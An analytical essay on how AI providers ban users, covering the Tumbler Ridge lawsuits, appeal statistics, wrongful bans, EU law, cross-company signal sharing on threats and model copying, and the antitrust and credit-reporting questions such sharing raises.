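OpenAI's own defence includes a possible example of a user switching to another provider. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises a motion in which OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. According to OpenAI, after a series of safer answers she wrote that she disliked the recent updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this version of events, and it doesn't establish that she used another model or what she got from it. If it is right, stricter answers drove her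 away much as a ban is supposed to, and she still carried out the attack. It also suggests that OpenAI needed no outside information to notice her, since 1,800 refusals are reason enough for a person to review a user's activity.

Researchers have better data on what people do after a social media platform bans them or closes their forum. In 2015 Reddit closed two large forums, one for mocking fat people and one for racism against Black people. Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues found in *You Can't Stay Here* (2017) that many of the regulars left Reddit, and that those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent. But Reddit closed forums rather than accounts, and the study did not track what the people who left did on other sites.

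*Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (2021), by Shiza Ali and colleagues, matched accounts that Twitter and Reddit had suspended with accounts on Gab, a site with looser rules. These people became more active and more toxic on Gab, but had a smaller potential audience. The sample included only people who had moved to Gab, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

The study most relevant to AI may be one about Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, which lost its web hosting in January 2021 and went offline for over a month. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2023 that the chance of an active Parler user visiting another fringe network on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 on phones, and that these users' total activity on fringe networks did not fall.

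Much of the benefit of a social media ban comes from separating someone from an audience. That benefit is mostly absent when the banned person was typing privately to Claude. Such a person also has no followers to rebuild elsewhere, so switching is easier than it was for Parler's users. But these studies measured posting by people who mostly enjoyed it, so their results can't be used to estimate how many people planning a crime would look for a second chatbot.

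### Losing sight of a dangerous user

Closing an account also leaves the provider less able to monitor the person. When the attacker opened a second account, OpenAI did not know that it had already banned this person for violence. A reviewer who saw an ambiguous message on that account would have lacked the best reason to take it seriously. Users also learn from a ban that someone has noticed their conduct. Banks must avoid giving customers this kind of warning when they report suspicious activity.

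Providers have at least three other responses, and they can combine them.

| Response | What the user loses | Can the provider still see them? | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | The whole service | Only if it spots a new account | The user returns or switches |
| Closer monitoring | Some privacy | Yes | A harmful answer gets through before anyone reads it |
| Limited capabilities | Help with certain subjects | Yes, unless the user leaves | Ordinary help turns out to be enough |
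| Police referral | Privacy, and possibly their freedom | Yes, if the account stays open | The police can't act or don't |

Monitoring means knowingly serving someone who may be planning a murder, even if it looks attractive after Tumbler Ridge. In the Florida case, two months of messages gave the police a stronger case than one evening of angry messages would have, but the woman was at risk throughout. The lawsuits also make monitoring legally risky for the provider. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting the Tumbler Ridge shooting by continuing to supply ChatGPT despite what it knew. Keeping an account open to watch it would give future plaintiffs the same argument, so a provider's lawyers will probably prefer a ban even when monitoring would be safer for the public.

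Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes limits that OpenAI announced on October 30. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. It will also be more careful with information a user could misuse when their recent chats show warning signs of violence. Neither limit requires knowing anything about the user beyond what they have typed. A historian of terrorism will get worse answers but keep her account, and a reviewer can still see what a worrying user asks next.

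Limits do little to stop a man who already has a gun, so stopping him falls to the police. OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house in the first half of the year. American law requires providers to report the abuse material they find, while reports of threats are largely voluntary. Police can properly examine 200 threats but not 100,000. The B.C. government (2026) wants Canada to set clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies, which would at least take the choice away from the company that faces the publicity.

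In a case like the June 2025 account, OpenAI could preserve the conversations, apply its strictest filters and call the police before telling the user anything or closing the account. The police could then check what they knew about her and say whether they wanted the account left open for a few days. If they said no, or had not replied within 48 hours, OpenAI would close it and watch for her return. The deadline has to be short because, until the account closes, OpenAI is still answering questions from someone it has reported as a possible killer.

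## Wrongful bans and the right to appeal

OpenAI had good reason to close the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, but AI providers also ban people who have done nothing wrong. The companies can count how many people appeal and how many succeed, but it is much harder to find out how many bans are mistakes.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes the clearest figures, which go back to July 2024. They first appeared in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), updated on July 23, has the newest figures.

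| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so the jump could come from fake accounts opened in bulk, a larger customer base or stricter automated screening. Wider grounds for bans don't explain the jump, because Anthropic had already added breaches of its contracts and of its rules on supported regions when it reported on the second half of 2025. Some banned customers may therefore have lost access because of where they live or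 who owns their company.

OpenAI is harder to assess. Its main *Trust & transparency* page gives figures for government data requests and child safety reports, but not for bans or appeals. It publishes its EU figures in separate spreadsheets. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the spreadsheets count a warning as a suspension and can record several actions against one piece of content, so adding up the entries would overstate how many people lost access.

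Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not Gemini. Complaint outcomes can vary widely among these services. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found that in the second half of 2025 YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6 per cent of the complaints it ruled on, and Google Shopping in 90.3 per cent. Shopping complaints are probably mostly about product listings, which sellers can often correct, so neither figure is a guide to bans from Gemini.

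### Why the success rate is not the error rate

In Anthropic's latest figures, about 3.5 per cent of banned accounts led to an appeal, and 10.6 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Assuming Anthropic judged every appeal correctly, it wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4 per cent, if everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, and about 1.2 million, or 10.6 per cent, if they were innocent as often as the people who appealed.

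The true figure probably lies between these. Someone running 5,000 fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so people who didn't appeal were probably guilty more often than those who did. But an innocent person may miss the email, or decide that signing up with Google is easier than appealing.

Anthropic also reviews its own decisions, so the 42,000 reversals leave out any mistakes it didn't recognise. If 60,000 of the people who appealed were innocent, another 18,000 wrongful bans would appear correct in the figures. Anthropic may also have reversed some bans out of leniency towards people who did break a rule.

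Outside review alone doesn't reliably show how often bans are wrong. Maynard found that very large platforms in the EU reversed 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million internal complaints with a reported outcome. When users went on to an independent dispute body, the platform lost 85.5 per cent of the 7,770 cases decided. People who persist that far probably have stronger cases than average. According to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*, some also win by default because the platform never sends the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) says that this content is missing in the vast majority of account suspension cases, so reviewers often can't tell whether a ban was right.

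A provider could measure its error rate by having outside reviewers check the full records of 2,000 randomly chosen bans, including ones nobody appealed. If they found 40 mistakes, the error rate would be about 2 per cent, give or take 0.6 percentage points. At that rate, a company that bans 11.4 million accounts in six months would ban roughly 230,000 of them wrongly.

### Belo, OpenAI, Google and Meta

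When Anthropic cut off the company Belo in April 2026, it told Belo by email only that it had broken the usage policy. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic did not explain which rule or how. Belo's chief executive therefore had no specific accusation to deny in his appeal, however quickly Anthropic read it. Anthropic also closed more than 60 accounts at once. If one employee had asked for something forbidden, closing that person's account would have been enough. Outsiders can't tell whether Belo got its accounts back because of its appeal or because of the public outcry. Other users said they had been submitting the same appeal form for months without result.

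OpenAI did better in part of its response to a mass suspension error on June 5, 2026. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces the company's status updates. OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 p.m., found that it had wrongly suspended some accounts, and reported at 7:09 p.m. that it had restored access. Two hours later it was still finding affected users. The updates didn't include the cause or the number of accounts affected. But OpenAI restored accounts without waiting for each person to appeal, and it worked on recovering their lost subscriptions and credits. A company can do this when its own system fails, because its records show which users the failure affected.

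One user may have suffered by appealing too early. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained that their appeal was automatically rejected before the company admitted the error, and that other people then got their accounts back. A support representative replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. Outsiders can't check either account. Support also said that nobody could start a second review once an appeal decision was final. Limiting repeat appeals is reasonable as long as the company makes an exception for new evidence, including its own discovery that its system was faulty.

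A user may also be worse off after a ban is reversed than before it. In *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives*, a forum thread about closures on June 25 and 26, one user got an account back with an apology but found it had reverted from a paid subscription to a free one.

The Google case shows why the size of the penalty matters. The journalist Adamya Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that on November 28 a developer named Noah posted that Google had disabled his account. He had been trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. Many developers concluded that they could lose their email and photos by using Gemini. Google restored the account within a day and said that its anti-hijacking systems had suspended it by mistake and that the suspension had "nothing to do with AI usage".

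Google added that its standard response to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user and then disable only that service. Its written policy also allows it to restrict the whole account after repeated violations. The standard response would not have helped Noah, because an anti-hijacking system can still lock someone out of everything. Millions of people saw his post, and a Google DeepMind employee publicly promised to help him, but as Sharma points out, most people have only the appeal form.

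Meta has gone furthest in automating both bans and appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, describes the Hansons, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. Meta accused them of fraud and deception, rejected their appeal a week later and told them they could not request another review. The article also reports that hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, and that Meta then banned the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but made no progress until the newspaper intervened.

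Meta says that its new AI tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff, and that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about. Even if both claims are true, the new tools could produce more wrongful bans if they make more decisions. If human staff made 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, the new tools would make 87 in the same number, but 174 in 20,000. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals.

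### When the evidence comes from somewhere else

There is no sign that any of these bans were based on conduct outside the companies' services. If they had been, the companies would have had much more trouble discovering their mistakes.

Suppose an electrician called Tom Reilly loses his AI account because a former business partner sent the provider a newspaper article about a different Tom Reilly, who was convicted of arson. The provider can't find the error by searching the electrician's chats, because the mistake is about which Tom Reilly was convicted. Engineers will probably notice a broken filter that suspends thousands of people in one afternoon, but a false match like this one affects a single customer.

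The evidence also comes from other people. A court may have sealed part of the case, and the newspaper may have since corrected its article. If the provider forwards the partner's email to the electrician, it exposes the partner to someone he may fear. Marinett described this conflict between accuser and accused at Twitch. If the electrician really is planning a fire, explaining the ban may lead him to destroy evidence.

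A fair procedure would have to deal with these difficulties and still tell him what he did wrong. The time limits here are suggestions.

1. The provider tells him on the day it acts what he has lost and for how long. If the police ask it to stay silent, it delays the message for 14 days and needs a fresh reason to delay it again.
2. It identifies the rule and the evidence, such as "a conviction for arson, reported in a newspaper in March 2019". He can check that statement, and it does not reveal who sent the article.
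3. He can answer before the ban takes effect, unless waiting would put someone in danger. A passport with a different date of birth might settle the matter in a minute.
4. A person who did not make the first decision reads his answer along with the original evidence. If the article gives no date of birth or address, the reviewer looks for the court record instead of trusting the match.
5. The reviewer decides within five working days. If the provider misses the deadline, he gets his account back, with stricter filters on dangerous subjects until it finishes.
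6. He can download his conversations and files throughout, apart from illegal material. After the closures of November 7, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026), some OpenAI users said they could no longer reach saved chats and memories.
7. The remedy repairs the whole mistake. The provider restores his paid plan and credits, refunds the lost days and corrects its records so that the same article doesn't trigger another ban. If the conviction turns out to be his but is 20 years old, it might limit help with incendiary devices and leave him the rest.

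The second and fourth steps matter most for outside conduct. Without them, a second person may just review the same mistaken identification on appeal.

### Why companies say less

OpenAI says it "may notify" users with details and reasons when it acts against them. This wording doesn't commit it to telling them anything, and companies have some good reasons not to.

Detailed explanations can help people evade detection. If OpenAI tells a fraudster that it linked his accounts through a shared payment card, he will use a different card next time. The company can usually avoid this by describing the conduct and keeping the detection method secret. For example, it can cite his request for phishing emails on June 3, which he already knows about.

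That compromise is weaker when describing the conduct would reveal who reported it. An independent reviewer could see all the evidence, challenge it on the customer's behalf and give him a summary that doesn't identify the person who reported him. But the customer would still be answering an accusation he couldn't fully see, so a provider should use such evidence only to restrict his access temporarily, and impose a lasting ban only if it finds evidence it can disclose.

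Cost is a less convincing reason. At ten minutes each, human review of Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would take about 66,000 hours, or six months' work for about 74 people. However, promising everyone a long human review may attract huge numbers of worthless appeals. Maynard found that in half a year YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for repeatedly filing plainly unfounded complaints. An AI provider could give accounts opened in bulk a standard explanation and a quick check, and save fuller review for customers with a payment history or months of ordinary use. This would disadvantage some genuine new users, who would need a way to request human review.

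OpenAI also warns that misuse of its complaints process may lead to action. The warning may be necessary, but a customer who has just lost an account could easily read it as a threat. OpenAI could say that losing an honest appeal never counts as misuse.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates how online services handle illegal and harmful content, already requires several of these steps. The GDPR adds others.

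| Rule | What the company must do | Does it reach chatbots? |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 17 | Give the facts and rule behind a restriction, and explain how to challenge it | Probably for published content; disputed for private chats |
| DSA, Article 20 | Accept free complaints for at least six months, and not leave the decision to software alone | As above |
| DSA, Article 21 | Engage in good faith with a certified outside body, whose decisions are not binding | As above |
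| DSA, Article 23 | Warn people before suspending them for frequently posting plainly illegal content | As above |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Give people a copy of their personal data and any available information about its source | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allow a person to contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human intervene | Only if the ban affects them seriously enough |

The European Commission says that platforms have reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the DSA took effect. Outside dispute settlement bodies have handled far fewer cases, although DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that five of them have handled tens of thousands of eligible disputes and decisions.

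Lawmakers designed most of these rules for social networks and marketplaces. Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply to online platforms, which store what users provide and spread it to the public. Publishing a custom version of ChatGPT is similar to posting on a social network, but asking it for a recipe is not. Article 17 applies more widely, to services that store information at a user's request. A chatbot that keeps conversation histories might qualify, although a company could argue that storage is only a minor part of generating an answer.

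The companies treat different parts of their services as covered by the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Anthropic says in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) that only "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT's chat interface, search function, custom versions and developer forum. OpenAI says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but it is unclear whether they can challenge every account closure.

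The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, but that doesn't settle whether banned users have a right to appeal. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine partly because it can search the web. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains that services in this category have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and that OpenAI must comply with the extra duties by January 2027.

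Those duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The duties do not include a right of appeal for banned users. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function in its own right, but argue that OpenAI may have to include it in the risk assessment anyway, as a system related to search. An auditor might then ask how often ChatGPT's safety systems ban innocent people, but the audit would not restore their accounts.

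The DSA also has a gap that could leave a user banned over a rumour of outside conduct with less protection than one banned for a prompt. Articles 17 and 20 cover restrictions imposed because information the user provided to the service was illegal or broke its terms. The electrician lost his account because of a newspaper article that someone else provided. Read literally, these articles would not require the provider to give him reasons or a complaint procedure, even if the DSA covered every private chat.

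The GDPR is more useful to him because it protects personal data wherever it comes from. Its Article 22 applies only if software alone made the decision and the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. OpenAI could dispute the first condition. Its report to the EU for 2024 said that human reviewers typically identified the violations that might lead to termination, and that a person also reviewed appeals. But the report also described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and could end access after repeated misuse. Human involvement has to be real to count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's dismissals of several drivers were automated decisions because the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

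It is unclear whether losing a chatbot is serious enough. Uber's drivers lost their income, and a freelance programmer who loses a coding agent might make a similar argument. A student who can switch to another free service has a weaker case. The bar may not be very high, though. A woman was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check, and in 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see. The same approach could work for a provider's detection methods.

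The electrician can use Article 15 to ask what data the provider holds about him and where it came from, without having to show that software banned him. The provider normally has a month to reply. Under Article 14, it should usually have told him about the article within a month of obtaining it, even if he hadn't asked. It can withhold details if disclosing them would harm other people's rights, so it may not have to name his former partner. Once he learns that the file contains another man's conviction, he can demand a correction under Article 16, but he still has no clear right to get the account back.

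## What happens when companies share signals about users

Signal sharing, in which companies pass each other information about users, accounts or attacks, is meant to stop people banned by one company from moving to another. Without it, an arsonist could open an account with Google minutes after OpenAI banned him, because Google wouldn't know what OpenAI had seen. But if the electrician's provider wrongly told its competitors that he was an arsonist, he could lose their services too, and would have to correct the mistake with each company. The risk to innocent people depends mostly on what the companies share.

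Attack patterns are the safest signals to share. If OpenAI finds a prompt that tricks models into writing malware, Google can use it to fix Gemini without learning who wrote it. Technical identifiers, such as an email address, a payment card or an IP address (the number of an internet connection), point to particular accounts. They can mislead, since a whole university may use a few IP addresses. A name is the riskiest signal to share because it lets a company look into the person's life outside the service, and because other people may have the same name.

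### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. All its members signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards;
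- threats, meaning attempts to access or manipulate models without permission, including information about "potential threat actors";
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a May 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, names the six companies taking part: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They do not include the company behind Grok or any Chinese developer. Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. One includes "threat actor profiling", so Anthropic could tell Google about a hacking group and Google could profile it. A man who uses ChatGPT to write threatening messages to his former wife doesn't fit any of the three categories.

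The information that members are known to have shared is mostly about attacks and defences. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts that could serve a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. The May brief says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, but gives no figures for signals, accounts or mistakes.

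The Frontier Model Forum plans to include other frontier AI companies and is exploring sharing with governments. Both steps would increase the harm a mistaken signal could do to users, since it would reach more companies and perhaps the police. The Forum warns that a vague mandate can overwhelm members with reports that lack context. It also expects companies to be reluctant to share if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

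### The campaign against model copying

American AI companies have shared more information about particular accounts when they suspected Chinese competitors of copying their models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that none of the three had responded by publication. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US House committee.

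Anthropic could hardly have caught the copying from any single prompt. A request to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests. It also used information from outside its service, matching technical data from some requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and comparing the timing of MiniMax's activity with that company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies confirmed that they had seen "the same actors and behaviors" on their own platforms.

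Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. On April 6, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such copying.

AI companies have good reason to want each other's help in finding fraudulent accounts. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place, and one reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A list of the payment cards behind those accounts could help Google find the reseller's Gemini accounts before anyone uses them to copy the model.

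But the same reseller mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Some of those customers may have been students or programmers who wanted to use Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. They were probably breaking its rules on supported regions, but an identifier from the network would make them look like part of an industrial copying operation. The companies also have a commercial interest in stopping the copying. Since the same few firms control most of the market, a customer they all suspect has few alternatives.

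### No sign of a shared list of banned people

No public document shows that AI companies keep a shared list of banned users. Anthropic and the Forum describe sharing jailbreaks, technical indicators and information about threat actors, which is much more limited than keeping a list that every provider checks before accepting a customer. People discussed such a list online in July 2026, but their discussion is not evidence that one exists.

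A user banned from ChatGPT currently has no documented reason to fear that Anthropic will close their Claude account because of it. Such a closure would be hard to rule out, though, because the Forum's exchanges are confidential and its rules would allow a member to identify a particular attacker. Two companies could also exchange names privately.

### Lists in other industries

Other industries have shared signals for years, and their schemes show how an AI version might work. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which technology companies set up in 2017, keeps a database of digital fingerprints, or hashes, of terrorist images, videos and documents. The database doesn't store the files themselves or any information about the people who posted them. Anthropic joined GIFCT in 2025, according to the organisation's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

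GIFCT (2025) counted about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024, for about 408,000 distinct items. When content matches a hash, each company decides what to do under its own rules, so removal is not automatic. Members can record whether they agree with an entry, but had done so for only about 2 per cent of the hashes. Most of that feedback was favourable, but it is little evidence about the other 98 per cent, which members may not have checked.

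Even a correct match can mislead. About three-quarters of the labels describing behaviour are for glorifying terrorism, and whether someone is glorifying terrorism depends partly on how they use the material. A historian who uploads an attacker's manifesto to Claude for a summary would produce the same match as an admirer.

Lantern, a child safety programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition, comes closer to sharing information about people. Its members can exchange account details as well as web addresses and hashes. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes how Twitch passed on signals about a user it had already reported to the authorities. Those signals led Meta to the Facebook account of a British children's football coach, who was apparently forcing boys to make abuse material. Meta then found its own evidence, including that he also seemed to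 be posing as a teenage girl on Instagram. British police later arrested him.

By the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 members, including three financial institutions. They shared 983,602 signals that year, of which 6,941, or 0.7 per cent, were account information. Companies reported taking action against 31,504 accounts, although the same report elsewhere gives 31,485. Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* gives 102,082 accounts for the year before. Companies report their results voluntarily and have changed how they count them, so the fall doesn't show that sharing had become less useful.

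Lantern's rules require a person to check a signal before a company shares it. The recipient must then investigate and may act only if it finds a violation of its own policies. The Tech Coalition doesn't publish how often a signal pointed to an innocent person. Members deleted 44,210 signals in 2025, but they also delete signals when a retention period ends, so the total doesn't show how many were mistaken.

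The nearest thing to a shared ban list is MATCH, Mastercard's database of merchants. Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025) requires banks that handle card payments for shops to report any shop they drop if they have reason to suspect fraud, too many disputed payments or certain other problems. They must report the shop within five days and include details of the owner. They must also search the database before accepting a new shop. Entries expire after five years.

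Mastercard explicitly allows banks to accept businesses on its list of terminated merchants, but Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* says most payment processors automatically reject listed businesses and owners. A list meant to prompt further investigation has therefore become close to an industry-wide ban. Visa has a similar list, which can include a business because its owner has a fraud conviction, so conduct outside the payment system can also count.

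Getting off these lists can be very hard. Stripe gives the example of a business with 125 Mastercard sales in a month and six disputed payments worth $6,250. If its bank drops it, the business qualifies for MATCH, even if it later wins the disputes. The bank that listed a shop can have the entry removed if the bank made a mistake, or if the problem was poor data security and the shop has fixed it. Other shops generally have to wait out the five years.

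Mastercard's search is also deliberately broad. An owner's first and last name are enough for a possible match, and the system looks for names that sound alike, such as "Lee", "Li" and "Leigh". This makes it harder for a fraudster to return under a slightly different spelling, but a bank that doesn't investigate the match may refuse a different person with the same or a similar name. Mastercard requires banks to confirm that a match is relevant, but neither its manual nor Stripe's guide includes figures on how often banks get this wrong.

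### What hashing protects

AI companies could compare records without sending each other readable lists of customers. OpenAI would run a banned user's email address through a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters, and send the string to Anthropic. The same address always produces the same string, and nobody can directly run the calculation backwards. Anthropic would hash its own customers' addresses with the same function and look for a match. If the banned user had no Claude account, Anthropic would see only a meaningless string.

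Someone with the list of hashes could still uncover the original data by guessing. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion a second could hash them all in ten seconds and check which hashes are on the list. The companies could add a secret key to the hash calculation, which would stop outsiders from doing this but not anyone who held the key. A more protective method, private set intersection, lets two companies find the records they have in common without revealing the rest.

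Hashing doesn't protect a customer whose record matches. Anthropic learns that this person had a ChatGPT account and that OpenAI banned it, which the customer would want to keep private. Anthropic still can't tell whether OpenAI was right to ban the account.

The method is also easy to evade. Some image hashes tolerate small changes to a picture, but changing one character of an email address produces a completely different hash. A determined attacker will use a new address. An innocent person who doesn't know about the list has no reason to change addresses and will keep matching it.

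### How one mistake becomes three

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three providers have the same 500 million users and each wrongly bans one user in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that an innocent user loses all three accounts is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion, so this would probably not happen to any of the 500 million.

If every provider copies the others' bans, a mistake by any one of them cuts a user off from all three. The chance of this happening is 1 − 0.999³, or about 3 in 1,000, which comes to 1.5 million people. Each provider's rate of wrongful bans also triples, even though its detection system is no worse.

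In practice, providers' mistakes are correlated because they look for similar warning signs. A novelist whose murder scenes confuse OpenAI's classifier may well confuse Google's too. Suppose that when one provider wrongly bans someone, each of the other two has a 10 per cent chance of doing the same, and that when two have done so, the third has a 50 per cent chance. Without any sharing, 25,000 innocent people would then lose all three accounts.

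The providers could also treat another company's ban as a reason to investigate. Suppose each one reviews the customer's activity on its own service and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of the others' mistaken bans.

| What providers do with each other's bans | People who wrongly lose all three, if errors are independent | If errors are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Probably none | 25,000 |
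| Copy them | 1.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Review them | About 3,800 | About 32,000 |

Correlation slightly weakens the case against sharing, since some of these people would have lost all access anyway. But copying still multiplies their number by more than 50, while review adds about 7,000 people.

The benefit of review depends on reviewers judging each case independently. If they trusted the first company and confirmed half of its mistakes, the figure would rise from 3,800 to about 375,000. Reviewers might well defer in this way, because one who clears a user OpenAI has banned will look careless if that user later hurts someone.

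Copying bans also makes weak evidence look strong. Suppose Anthropic bans someone by mistake and Google copies the ban. OpenAI then sees that two companies have banned the same person and may conclude that both found misuse, when only Anthropic reviewed the person's conduct. A shared record would need to show which company made the original finding, so that nobody counts it twice.

### Antitrust law

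An AI company acting alone can usually turn away a customer, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to turn away the same customer. Courts call such an agreement a joint refusal to deal, or a group boycott. They treat some boycotts as automatically illegal, particularly when powerful companies try to shut out a competitor. In other cases, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

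Two Supreme Court cases show the difference between sharing facts and agreeing on a ban. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers had shared information about builders who ordered more cement than a job needed in order to exploit a fixed price. The Court allowed it because the sellers were protecting themselves against fraud and had not agreed on whom to serve. In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Court held that the boycott was illegal, and would have been even if the copying was also illegal.

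The campaign against model copying could resemble either case. If Anthropic gives Google the IP addresses of a suspected copying network and Google decides for itself how to respond, they are acting much like the cement makers. If the companies agree to ban any firm that one of them accuses, they look more like the dress designers, especially since the accused firm is a competitor. A joint ban on an ordinary criminal would be easier to defend, but separate decisions would still be safer.

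The companies have not settled how much legal protection they need. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver for the three companies to coordinate on safety. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. As Claims Journal describes it, the exemption is for sharing information, so an agreement to ban the same customers would presumably still carry antitrust risk.

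### Credit-reporting law

The operator of a central list might also have to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the American law on credit reports and background checks. The act can apply to an organisation that regularly collects information about people's character or reputation so that others can decide whether to give them credit, insurance, a job or certain other things. This can include a nonprofit that companies run together. ChexSystems, which tells American banks about people's past problems with bank accounts, operates under the act.

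It is unclear whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers decisions about access to a chatbot, but a database that providers checked before accepting customers would work very much like ChexSystems, which banks check before opening accounts. If OpenAI told Google directly about its own experience with a customer, the act probably would not apply, because it exempts a company's first-hand reports. The exemption would not protect an organisation that combined reports from several providers. The act protects only individuals, so it would not cover a list of companies suspected of copying models.

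If the act applied, the organisation would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and would normally have 30 days to investigate a complaint. A provider that refused someone because of a report would have to tell them and identify the organisation that supplied it, so the electrician would at least know which organisation to send his passport to.

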